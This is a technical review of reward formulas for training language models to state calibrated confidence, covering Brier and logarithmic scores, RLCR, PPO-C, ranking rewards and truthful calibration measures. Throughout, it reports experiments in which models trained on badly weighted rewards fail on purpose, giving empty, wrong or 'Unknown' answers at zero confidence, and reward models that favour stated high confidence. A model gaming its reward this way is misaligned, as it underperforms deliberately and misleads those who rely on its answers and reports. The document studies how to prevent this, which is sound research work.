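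That is no longer a competitive score. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54. Claude Fable 5.1 would lead a ranking by accuracy alone, with 68%, but its score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini's published figures imply that it answered roughly 59% right and 5% wrong.

The company's Intelligence Index doesn't use this score, however. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on these questions and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate, h, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not right. If d is the share of all responses that are not right, answering one more question instead of abstaining raises the index on average when p, the chance of being right, exceeds 1/(1 + 2d − h). For a model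 that abstains on everything, the threshold is one third. For a model that gets half the questions right and answers half of the rest wrongly, it is two thirds. With Claude Fable 5.1's figures, it is about 100%, so even replacing an abstention with a right answer would leave the index almost unchanged. The right answer raises accuracy, but it also raises the hallucination rate, because the same number of wrong answers is divided by fewer responses that are not right.

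## Paying for a correct answer and an accurate confidence score together

A stated confidence gives the user more information than an abstention does, but a proper score for that confidence can't be the whole reward. If the Brier score is the only reward, a model can earn the maximum by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, as shown in the first section.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tried the Brier score as the only reward. They started with a model they had already trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two different paragraphs. It answered 63% of them correctly. Further training on the Brier score alone reduced its accuracy to zero. The model gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its stated confidence was always accurate.

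The obvious repair is to reward right answers as well. Whether this works depends on how the two rewards compare in size.

### Adding a Brier score to the reward for correctness

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. It gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared distance between the stated confidence and the outcome:

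f(c) = 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer,

g(c) = −c² for a wrong answer.

With a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. With a confidence of 0, both earn 0. An honest model with belief p has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises as p goes from 0 to 1, so the formula meets the effort condition. Even with a belief of 30%, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.09, compared with 0 for failing on purpose.

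The theorem shows that, for any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the chance that the answer is right. It also shows that, among answers with honest confidence, the one most likely to be right has the highest expected reward. If a model gives one candidate answer a 50% chance of being right and another a 30% chance, the expected rewards with honest confidence are 0.25 and 0.09, so it does best to choose the first.

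They trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each came with eight paragraphs. In a third of the questions one of the two necessary paragraphs was missing, and in another third both were, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. It wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence. These are the results on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, and on six datasets from outside the training material:

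| Training | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other datasets: right | Other datasets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten bins of answers, sorted by confidence. RLCR reduced it from 0.37 to 0.03 but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On mathematics problems, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy hardly changed (72.7% against 72.9%).

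A model that always states the same confidence can have a low calibration error if that number happens to be close to its average accuracy. The model trained only on correctness stated a confidence between 85% and 100% on almost everything, so it looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where every method got roughly 90% right. A second measure avoids this problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. On HotpotQA it was 0.50 after training only on correctness, which is no better than random, and 0.69 after RLCR.

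Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, not the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-only model to write the same kind of analysis, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. The gain also varied between models. On HotpotQA, the error fell from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo 2 7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen 3 8B.

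### How much weight the confidence score can have

Damani and colleagues extend their theorem to any proper score that is bounded, meaning that the penalty has a limit. Read quickly, this suggests that any bounded score is safe to add. Their proof has a stricter condition. Let λ be the reward for a right answer, and let S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) be the penalties for a right and a wrong answer given with confidence p. Accuracy is safe only if

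S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p.

For the Brier score, the left side is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so a reward of 1 for a right answer is just enough. Doubling the Brier penalty raises that maximum to 2, so the same reward is too small even though the score is still bounded. For the logarithmic score, the left side is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no fixed reward for a right answer is enough.

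Tan and colleagues prove a more general theorem, in which the extra reward for being right can itself depend on the stated confidence. It works as a checklist for any pair of smooth functions f and g:

- f′(c)/(c − 1) equals g′(c)/c for every c. Call this common ratio h(c).
- h(c) is never positive.
- f(c) is at least as large as g(c) as c approaches 0.

A formula that meets all three conditions is proper, and an honest model's expected reward never falls when its chance of being right rises. A formula that breaks any of the conditions lacks at least one of these properties. If h(c) is also negative for every c, only honest reporting maximizes the expected reward, and a higher chance of being right always increases it.

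The conditions on h(c) concern honesty and restate the slope test from the first section.

The comparison of f and g near zero concerns effort. An honest model with belief c has an expected reward of c f(c) + (1 − c) g(c), and the slope of this is

f(c) − g(c) + [c f′(c) + (1 − c) g′(c)].

The part in square brackets is zero for any proper formula, which leaves f(c) − g(c). A slightly better chance of being right therefore raises the expected reward exactly when a right answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one at the same confidence. Since f rises with confidence and g falls, the gap is smallest near c = 0, so it is enough to check it there.

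Take the Brier score with a weight of k, so that f(c) = 1 − k(1 − c)² and g(c) = −kc². The slopes are 2k(1 − c) and −2kc, and both ratios come to −2k, which is negative for any positive weight. Near c = 0, however, f − g is 1 − k. The formula therefore passes with any weight up to 1 and fails with any larger weight. The same steps give the rest of this table:

| Formula | f(c) | g(c) | h(c) | f − g near c = 0 | Passes |
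|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes, but every confidence earns the same |
| Brier alone | −(1 − c)² | −c² | −2 | −1 | No |
| Brier, weight 1 (RLCR) | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | −2 | 0 | Yes |
| Brier, weight 2 | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | −4 | −1 | No |
| Logarithmic alone | ln c | ln(1 − c) | −1/(c(1 − c)) | −∞ | No |
| Logarithmic, weight 1 | 1 + ln c | ln(1 − c) | −1/(c(1 − c)) | −∞ | No |
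| Brier–log hybrid | c | c + ln(1 − c) | −1/(1 − c) | 0 | Yes |

With a Brier weight of 2, an honest model that believes its answer has probability c of being correct has an expected reward of c(2c − 1). Failing on purpose therefore earns more reward whenever c is below one half, as explained in the first section. For a general weight k above 1, the break-even belief is 1 − 1/k, which is 75% for a weight of 4. For the logarithmic score with a weight of 1, it is about 65%.

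A developer might want this effect. Tan and colleagues count an abstention as a wrong answer, so "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 earns 0, the same as a deliberate mistake. With a Brier weight of 2, the model does best to abstain when its chance of being correct is below 50% and to report its honest confidence when the chance is higher. For an abstention threshold of t, the weight would be 1/(1 − t). The drawback is that the formula gives the same reward for "I don't know" and for gibberish, though only "I don't know" helps the user.

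Tan and colleagues propose a related method for setting such a threshold. They take a formula that passes, choose a confidence level q, and subtract f(q) from the reward for a right answer and g(q) from the reward for a wrong one. For the Brier score, abstaining is better when c is below 2q, not just below q as they describe. An honest model's expected reward for answering is (c − q)², which increases with c only above q, while abstaining with a confidence of 0 earns q². If q is 30% and the model's belief is 50%, an honest answer has an expected reward of 0.04, and abstaining earns 0.09.

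### Deliberate failure in training

Tan and colleagues tested these predictions on the mathematics datasets BigMath and DeepMath and on two versions of HotpotQA. HotpotQA-Modified follows the design of Damani and colleagues: its easy questions come with both necessary paragraphs, its medium ones with one and its hard ones with neither. The other version keeps all the paragraphs. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B for 500 steps on each, with 64 questions per step and eight responses per question. The table shows the percentage of right answers:

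| Dataset | Correctness only | Brier, weight 1 | Brier, weight 2 | Logarithmic, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, easy | 95.4 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 93.9 |
| BigMath, medium | 75.5 | 74.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3 | 31.2 | 31.9 | 27.5 |
| DeepMath, easy | 53.1 | 51.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepMath, medium | 39.4 | 38.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepMath, hard | 41.9 | 39.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HotpotQA-Modified, easy | 62.7 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 20.2 |
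| HotpotQA-Modified, medium | 42.5 | 41.8 | 23.2 | 6.2 |
| HotpotQA-Modified, hard | 21.0 | 20.3 | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| HotpotQA | 65.7 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 64.7 |

Training on the logarithmic score alone harmed accuracy as much as training on the Brier score alone, with at most 0.03% of answers correct in every row. With a Brier weight of 1, which passes the test, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of that from training on correctness.

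The results on HotpotQA-Modified match the prediction most closely. With a Brier weight of 2, the model lost 16% of its right answers on the easy questions, 45% on the medium ones and 54% on the hard ones. This fits a model that fails on purpose when its belief is low, which happens more often when paragraphs are missing. The logarithmic score has a higher break-even belief and caused larger losses at every difficulty level. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

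A developer could easily miss this. On all of HotpotQA-Modified, the model answered 27.9% of questions correctly before reinforcement learning and 28.6% after it with a Brier weight of 2. Without the comparison run, which reached 42.0%, the change would look like a small improvement.

The larger Qwen 3 4B showed the same pattern on HotpotQA-Modified. A Brier weight of 2 reduced its accuracy from 66.6% to 64.9% on easy questions, from 43.4% to 32.2% on medium ones and from 21.3% to 13.8% on hard ones. A weight of 1 also lowered accuracy, by 3.7 points on medium questions and 2.5 on hard ones, so deliberate failure may not explain the whole loss. When Tan and colleagues trained this model on the Brier score or the logarithmic score alone, it answered at most 1% of questions correctly.

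On DeepMath, Qwen 3 4B's accuracy did not collapse under either of the formulas that had reduced the smaller model's accuracy to zero. It got 69.1% right with a Brier weight of 2 and 78.7% with the logarithmic score, compared with 45.3% when trained on correctness alone. These figures are hard to interpret because many of the model's responses were in an invalid format, which affects measured accuracy.

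The same faulty formula therefore ruined accuracy on one mathematics dataset and barely changed it on another. The models' starting accuracies may partly explain this. With a Brier weight of 2, f − g is 4c − 1, which is positive above a belief of 25%. A model with a belief of 40% would gain most from total failure, but it would also gain from a small improvement, and training moves in small steps. Below 25%, even a small drop in accuracy increases the expected reward. Qwen 2.5 3B started at 16% on DeepMath, where it collapsed, and at 44% on HotpotQA, where it lost almost nothing. Qwen 3 4B started at 33% on DeepMath.

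This can't be the full explanation, because the hard BigMath questions started at 8% and still rose to 32%. Perhaps what the model learned from the easier BigMath questions carried over to the hard ones. The models also started heavily overconfident, so their early rewards were far from those of an honest model.

### Why an earlier experiment found no deliberate failure

Damani and colleagues had already tested the logarithmic score with a weight of 1 and saw deliberate failure only in an artificial task. There, the model saw up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. The prompt also allowed it to answer −1, which was never right, with a confidence of 0. The model predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly under the Brier score, but under the logarithmic score it soon answered −1 almost every time.

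The test predicts both results. At a belief of 34.4%, an honest guess has an expected reward of about 0.12 under the Brier formula and −0.30 under the logarithmic one. The prompt also made deliberate failure easy to discover by describing the exact response that would earn 0.

They saw no sign of this behaviour when they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA with the logarithmic formula. The model got 59.5% right, compared with 62.1% for RLCR and 63.0% for training on correctness. They concluded that the formula may do no harm on many datasets, and that this depends on the data and the model's size.

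But their comparison may have missed some of the harm. It used only questions with both necessary paragraphs present, while two thirds of the training questions lacked at least one. In the later experiments by Tan and colleagues, Qwen 3 4B lost only 3.8 points with the logarithmic formula on questions with both paragraphs, close to the 3.5 points that the 7-billion-parameter model lost. But it lost 17.1 points when one paragraph was missing and 10.8 when both were. The larger model may also have lost more on the questions that the comparison left out.

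### Clipping the logarithmic score

Developers usually cap the penalty of a logarithmic score by clipping the confidence. The grader treats any confidence below a small number ε as ε and any confidence above 1 − ε as 1 − ε. The clipped score is still proper. If the model's belief is beyond one of these limits, all reports beyond that limit get the same score, and no other report has a higher expected score.

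Clipping also bounds the score, so a fixed reward for correctness can be enough. The penalties for a right and a wrong answer now differ by at most ln((1 − ε)/ε). If ε is 0.001, this is about 6.9, so a reward of 1 for a right answer is enough if the logarithmic score has a weight of at most 1/6.9, or about 0.145. If ε is 1/203, the largest safe weight is 1/ln 202, or about 0.19.

Tan and colleagues tested that second weight. Their model output its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, and they converted the lowest value to 1/202, just inside the safe range. On all four datasets, accuracy stayed within about 1.2 points of the accuracy from training on correctness. On DeepMath, it was slightly higher at every difficulty level.

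A developer has to reduce the weight of the logarithmic score as well as clip the confidence. With a weight of 1 and the same lowest confidence of 1/202, the formula reduced accuracy on DeepMath to zero. But a lower weight leaves less reward for calibration. On HotpotQA-Modified, the model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10.3 points with the lower-weight logarithmic formula and by 6.1 points with the weight-1 Brier formula.

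### Training the confidence without training the answer

A developer can also prevent deliberate failure without rewarding correctness. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used the clipped logarithmic score as the only reward for the content of a response. Taken alone, that formula is among the worst in the table, but they had the model write its answer first and then treated that answer as a fixed part of the prompt. The model stated its confidence in a second step, and training reinforced only that step. Because the reward never reinforced a wrong answer, the model could not learn to fail deliberately in order to make its stated confidence accurate.

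Training the confidence might still have changed the answers indirectly, because the same network produces both, but there was little sign of this. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Llama 3 8B got 63.1% right before and after training. Its calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023, and the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.59 to 0.86. Qwen 2.5 3B's calibration error fell from 0.533 to 0.148, and its accuracy also stayed the same.

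The improvement carried over to MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, where the model trained on TriviaQA had a calibration error of 0.115, compared with 0.448 for the untrained model. On CommonsenseQA, the trained model's calibration error was 0.293, no better than the untrained model's 0.282, although its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones more often.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues had the model state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, which affects the best report. They set ε to 0.001, so a wrong answer scores ln 0.001, about −6.9, with a confidence of 10 and about −2.3 with a confidence of 9. For a right answer, stating 10 instead of 9 adds only about 0.1. A model therefore does best to state 10 only when its belief is above 97.8%, and to state 9 for beliefs between about 85.5% and 97.8%. Tan and colleagues prove that with any proper formula and a fixed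 list of confidence values, one of the two values on either side of the belief is always a best report, though not always the nearer one.

The disadvantage of separating the two steps is that the reward can't improve the answers. Damani and colleagues compared this approach with RLCR on HotpotQA. They took a model already trained on correctness and applied the Brier score only to its analysis and confidence. Its accuracy stayed at 62.0%, and its calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. But its confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, since a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 53% of the time, compared with 69% for RLCR. They suggest that learning to answer and learning to judge the answer may help each other. They also note that the model trained on correctness may have been a poor starting point, so the comparison doesn't settle the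 question.

ConfTuner (Li et al., 2025) also targets only confidence, not accuracy. According to Tan and colleagues, it uses a version of the Brier score for a fixed list of confidence values. The score serves as the objective for supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on prepared examples, rather than as a reward for responses the model generates during training.

### Formulas that pass but lean to one side

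All strictly proper formulas have the same best report, the true belief, but they differ in how much they penalize overstating or understating it. With a Brier weight of 1, the loss from reporting c instead of the true belief p is (c − p)², so overstating a belief by 20 points is penalized as much as understating it by the same amount. With the Brier–log hybrid, a model with a belief of 70% loses 0.130 by reporting 90% and 0.047 by reporting 50%, so a model that is unsure of its own belief does better to err on the low side.

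The abstention schemes of the previous section help explain the difference. Tan and colleagues show that, apart from constants added to the rewards for right and wrong answers, any formula that passes their checklist is a weighted average of schemes that penalize a wrong answer by t/(1 − t), taken over many thresholds t. Weighting every threshold equally gives the hybrid. A weight of 2(1 − t), which counts low thresholds more heavily, gives the Brier formula of RLCR. The hybrid therefore puts more weight than RLCR on thresholds near 100%, where the penalty for a wrong answer is very large.

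Tan and colleagues ranked eight such formulas by how much overconfidence each should produce, from most to least. Training on correctness comes first because it doesn't penalize overconfidence, and the hybrid comes last. Between them are the Brier formula and two adjustable families, one leaning towards overconfidence and the other towards underconfidence. The researchers suggest that leaning in one direction may be useful when a model is too small, or too hard to train, to be both accurate and well calibrated.

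The formulas at the ends of this range gave the expected results. On BigMath, the average confidence of Qwen 2.5 3B exceeded its accuracy by 31.7 points after training on correctness, by 18.3 points with the most overconfident of the adjustable formulas, and by 0.5 points with the hybrid. The formulas in the middle followed the expected order less reliably. On HotpotQA-Modified, one formula designed to lean towards overconfidence left the model overconfident by 1.3 points, while the Brier formula left it overconfident by 6.1. A formula's lean also doesn't determine whether the model ends up over- or underconfident. On HotpotQA, all eight formulas left it overconfident by more than ten points.

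The hybrid had a more serious problem on DeepMath, where Qwen 2.5 3B got only 26.4% of the questions right after training with it, compared with 42.4% after training on correctness and 40.6% with the Brier formula. This happened even though the hybrid passes the test. The model had no incentive to fail deliberately, since an honest attempt has a higher expected reward whenever the model thinks it has any chance of being right.

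A weak incentive to improve may be part of the reason. The slope f − g measures how fast the expected reward rises as an honest model becomes more likely to be right. At a belief of 16%, about where this model started on DeepMath, the slope is 1 for training on correctness, 0.32 for the Brier formula and 0.17 for the hybrid. Before training a model that starts out getting most questions wrong, a developer can compare this slope across formulas, as well as check that it is never negative.

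## Confidence bonuses in RLHF and calibration scores that fail the properness test

The formulas in the last section require a way to check whether an answer is right. Many requests, such as those for a letter or advice, have no answer key, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask people which of two responses is better and train a second network, the *reward model*, to give the preferred response a higher score. That score becomes the reward. The reward model can learn to give a bonus for confidence even if nobody writes one into the process.

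### Reward models that prefer high confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on about 3,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark that labels one response in each pair as better. They added a prompt asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10 and attached a random score to each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3).

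In one test, ArmoRM, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B, scored two copies of the same response that differed only in the confidence number they stated. It scored the high-confidence copy higher for 2,884 of the better responses and the low-confidence copy higher for 89. For the worse responses, the split was 2,598 to 374. In another test, the better response in each pair stated low confidence and the worse response stated high confidence. ArmoRM scored the worse response higher in 59% of these pairs, compared with 8% when neither response stated a confidence.

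All 15 reward models tested preferred high confidence on the worse responses. Much of this preference came from the prompt. Without it, ArmoRM's preference on the worse responses shrank to 1,510 against 1,358, though 13 of the 15 models still leaned towards high confidence.

Llama 3 8B was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO) against a reward model that had the same bias as ArmoRM. Some of the prompts asked Llama to state its confidence. After training, it got 50.3% of object-counting questions right and had a calibration error of 0.497. Accuracy and calibration error add up to 1 here, as they do when a model states 10 out of 10 every time. On CommonsenseQA, the same sum suggests that average confidence rose from about 93% to nearly 100%. The effect on Mistral 7B was weaker, with calibration error rising slightly on five of six datasets.

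### A correction that is linear in confidence

Leng and colleagues tried two repairs. One, PPO-M, retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence scores on better responses and low scores on worse ones. After retraining, the Llama reward model preferred high confidence on 64% of the better responses and 38% of the worse ones. But the retraining only compares high scores with low ones, never 7 with 10. An ideal reward model trained this way would favour a high score whenever a response is more likely to be a better one than a worse one, so it would teach the language model little about how confident to be.

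PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward by hand. It removes the stated confidence from the response before scoring it, then calculates

reward = R + w(R − M)(c − 0.5),

where R is the reward model's score, M is a running average of past scores, c is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is 2. A response that scores above average therefore earns more with high confidence, and one that scores below average earns more with low confidence.

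The formula is linear in c, with a slope of 2(R − M), so the best report is 100% when the response's expected score is above the running average and 0% when it is below, however small the margin. If right answers score one point above average and wrong answers one point below, the expected slope is 2(2p − 1), twice that of the linear formula in the first section. PPO-C therefore isn't proper.

It also only just avoids rewarding bad work. At a confidence of c = 0, the reward is R − (R − M) = M, so every response earns the running average regardless of quality. If w were above 2, worse responses would earn more than better ones at that confidence.

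Yet calibration improved. These are the results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without writing out its reasoning. "Sorting" is the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, with 0.50 being no better than random:

| Training | CommonsenseQA: right | Calibration error | Sorting | TruthfulQA: right | Calibration error | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 71.8% | 0.21 | 0.59 | 41.1% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
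| PPO, biased reward model | 77.5% | 0.22 | 0.51 | 44.1% | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.12 | 0.56 | 47.0% | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.05 | 0.58 | 44.6% | 0.35 | 0.49 |

PPO-C had a lower calibration error than PPO with the biased reward model on all six datasets, but its sorting score stayed between 0.49 and 0.59. The model mostly lowered its confidence on right and wrong answers alike. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it got 10% right, and its calibration error of 0.80 implies an average confidence of about 91%. That is lower than the 100% under the biased reward model, but still far above its accuracy.

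So the formula can be improper even though calibration improved. It favours an extreme report only if the model can predict whether its response will beat the average. If it can't, the expected slope is close to zero, and the upward and downward pushes on its confidence largely cancel. A model that starts near the top of the scale has more room to move down than up, which may be why its confidence fell.

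Another experiment by Leng and colleagues, which held M at its initial value instead of updating it, supports this explanation. PPO tends to raise scores, so most responses would probably beat a fixed average, and the formula would then favour 100% confidence nearly everywhere. The trained model behaved almost exactly as this predicts. On GSM8K, it got 11.7% right with a calibration error of 0.883, which again add up to 1. The running average seems to have kept PPO-C away from this extreme.

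The calibration error also depends on the size of w. Raising w from 0.5 to 1 and then 2 reduced the error on CommonsenseQA from 0.16 to 0.12 and then 0.05. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.01 and then rose to 0.03, as it would if the model's confidence fell below its accuracy and kept falling.

Later work with checkable answers has mostly used proper scores. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) arrives at RLCR's formula by averaging rewards that each have a single threshold for answering, as in the last section. PPO-C in effect has one threshold, the running average, so it can't reward anything finer than "above" or "below". According to Tan and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the logarithmic score to longer texts by having the model state a confidence for each sentence and a judge decide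 whether the sentence is true. These methods need a way to check facts, which PPO-M and PPO-C don't, so they can't fully replace those two in RLHF.

### The gap between confidence and a smoothed accuracy

Tan and colleagues also name two 2026 rewards that are not proper, although both were designed for models with checkable answers. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, use

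−|c − T|, where T = λA + (1 − λ)Y.

Here Y is 1 if the response is right and 0 if it is wrong, A is the share of right answers in its GRPO group, and λ sets the mix of Y and A. A is meant to steady the training, because with Y alone the push on confidence changes direction whenever the model goes from a right answer to a wrong one.

Absolute distance favours the median of the target, as the first section explained, so the best report depends on λ. Suppose a group has eight responses, each with the same independent chance of being right, and the model can't tell which ones are. The best reports are then:

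| Belief | Own answer only (λ = 0) | Equal mix (λ = 0.5) | Group only (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 75% | 63% |
| 70% | 100% | 81% | 75% |
| 90% | 100% | 94% | 88% |

Below 50%, the distortion lowers the reported confidence, so with an equal mix a belief of 30% becomes a report of 19%. The group's accuracy removes most of the distortion, but it gives every response to a question the same target. If the model gets a question right half the time and can tell its good attempts from its bad ones, a target based only on the group gives it no reason to report higher confidence in the good ones.

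Squaring the distance would make the mean of T the best report, and in the case above that mean equals the model's belief. Ma and colleagues prove that their approach leads to honest confidence, but they assume a strictly proper score, and the absolute distance isn't strictly proper.

Qwen 3 8B, trained on mathematics problems, had an average calibration error across five benchmarks of 0.128 with the mixed target, 0.138 with the model's own answer alone as the target, and 0.209 with the group alone. Based on the table of best reports, one would expect the group target to have the lowest error.

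The results on the separate benchmarks help explain this. On MATH-500, where the models got about 90% right, the group target gave a lower error than the own-answer target (0.038 against 0.068). On the 2025 AIME, a harder competition where they got under a third right, it gave a much higher error (0.433 against 0.141), nearly all of it from overconfidence. The own-answer target favours a report of 0% for any belief below one half, which may have offset some of the model's overconfidence on hard problems.

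The mixed version also did slightly better than RLCR. It got 60.8% right, against 56.5% for RLCR, which had a calibration error of 0.139. But besides changing the score, Ma and colleagues trained the answer only on correctness and the confidence only on the formula above. RLCR applies a single reward to both. When they removed this separation, the calibration error doubled to 0.258 and accuracy fell to 57.3%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether the absolute distance is a good choice.

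### Rewarding the order of confidence

In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) wanted a model whose least confident answers could go to a human. *Coverage* is the share of questions the model answers itself, and *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the confidence threshold for answering lowers coverage and, if confidence is informative, also lowers risk. The area under the risk-coverage curve averages risk over all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better.

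Their reward ranks the responses in a training batch by stated confidence. A right answer receives a positive weight that depends on its rank, and a wrong answer at that rank receives the negative of that weight. In a batch of four, the weights from least to most confident are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08. In their batches of 1,536, the top weight is about 7.9, the middle one 0.69 and the lowest almost zero.

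A response with belief p has an expected reward of (2p − 1) times its weight. At a belief of 70%, the expected reward is 0.28 in the middle of the ranking and 3.2 at the top, so the best report is 100%. At 30%, the best report is 0%, because the expected loss there is almost zero. The distortion is as large as under the linear formula.

Luo and colleagues say that the reward was meant to produce a good ranking, not calibration. But the confidences that maximize each answer's own reward don't produce a good ranking either. Suppose the model gives four answers and believes they have a 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% chance of being correct. Their expected rewards total 2.60 if the stated confidences put them in the right order, but only 2.00 if all four are stated at 100% and share the average weight. However, GRPO reinforces each response for its own reward, not for the batch's total, and moving the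 60% answer to the top raises its expected reward from 0.05 to 0.42. Once all four are at 100%, lowering the confidence of any one of them doesn't increase its reward.

Training stopped well short of this. Luo and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 7B after three kinds of training, using only questions that all three versions got right or all three got wrong. Average confidence was 89% on right answers and 52% on wrong ones with the ranking reward, compared with 45% and 39% with RLCR. Among the most confident tenth of answers to HotpotQA questions, 66.0% were right with the ranking reward and 53.5% with RLCR. But the ranking reward led to a much higher calibration error, 0.24 compared with 0.05 for RLCR.

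Luo and colleagues looked for a confidence threshold that would give at least 75% accuracy on medical exam questions. For the model trained on ranking, the threshold had to be 100%, and 78.9% of the answers that met it were right. About one in five answers given with 100% confidence was therefore wrong. This figure is rough because only 3% of the test questions, about 38, met the threshold.

If the stated confidences rank answers well, a developer can fix their scale afterwards with a function that maps each stated confidence to the accuracy observed at that level. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests this for a related reward that trains confidence for coverage. However, the function can't separate answers that share the same stated confidence. The same paper notes that a model with only a few distinct confidence values offers only a few possible thresholds, and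 the best reports under the ranking reward would have this limitation.

### Calibration error as a reward or a grade

The calibration errors quoted so far are all versions of *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers. Each bin counts in proportion to its number of answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total.

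Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right and states 60% confidence every time. All its answers fall into one bin where confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is 0, a perfect score, even though the stated confidence doesn't help the user tell which answers to trust.

An honest model can even get a worse ECE than one that misreports. Suppose a model's beliefs are 90% on half the questions and 30% on the other half. If it reports these beliefs, chance will make each bin's accuracy differ a little from them, and its expected ECE is about 0.04. If it reports 60% for every question, the chance differences partly cancel, and its expected ECE is about 0.03. The Brier penalty favours honesty, since it is 0.15 for the honest reports and 0.24 for the constant 60%.

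Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove more generally that under ECE and the other calibration measures known before their paper, replacing every report with the average report never raises the error, whatever the outcomes. This holds for ECE because positive and negative gaps between reports and outcomes can cancel within a bin but not between bins. A model trained only to lower its ECE could therefore do best by learning its average accuracy and always reporting that as its confidence.

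*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) began the systematic study of this problem. It calls a measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the lowest expected penalty, at least approximately, by reporting them. The paper studies forecasters who see each outcome before making the next forecast, which allows another kind of manipulation.

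In one example, each round has three events: a coin flip, an event that never happens and an event that always does. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. After 100 rounds, the number of heads will probably differ from 50 by a few, which counts as a calibration error. A strategic forecaster also says 50% for the coin. If it comes up heads, this forecaster then says 50% for the impossible event, and if it comes up tails, 50% for the certain one. Exactly half of the events forecast at 50% then happen, so the calibration error is 0, even though one forecast in every round is deliberately wrong.

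Proper scores don't have this weakness, but they don't measure calibration alone. A forecaster who correctly gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads still gets a Brier penalty of 0.25 on every flip. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore looked for a truthful measure that goes to zero for calibrated forecasts and stays high for miscalibrated ones. Their measure is a smoothed calibration error on a random subset of the forecasts. The forecaster can't know which past errors will count, so it gains little by compensating for them. However, honesty is optimal only up to a constant factor.

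*Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) finds that U-Calibration, a measure based on the decisions people make with forecasts, also penalizes honest forecasters far more than strategic ones. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that, for forecasts made one after another, no measure can be exactly truthful and also meet the two basic requirements for measuring calibration.

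Exact truthfulness is possible when all the forecasts come before any outcome, which is closer to how developers test language models. Hartline and colleagues split the forecasts into two bins at a random boundary. In each bin, they add up the differences between forecasts and outcomes and square the total. They then add the two squares, divide by N², where N is the number of forecasts, and average over all possible boundaries. The expected score equals the same calculation with the true probabilities p in place of the outcomes, plus Σp(1 − p)/N², which comes from chance and doesn't depend on the forecasts. Honest forecasts make the first part zero, so no other forecasts can have a lower expected score.

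This measure is more useful for evaluating a model than for rewarding it during training. In the example above, with 100 questions drawn at random from the two kinds, the honest model has an expected error of 0.0015, and the model that always reports 60% has an expected error of 0.0024. The second model's measured error varies by chance from one test to the next by more than this difference, so a single batch would provide little evidence of which model was better. The Brier score separates the two far more reliably on the same number of questions.

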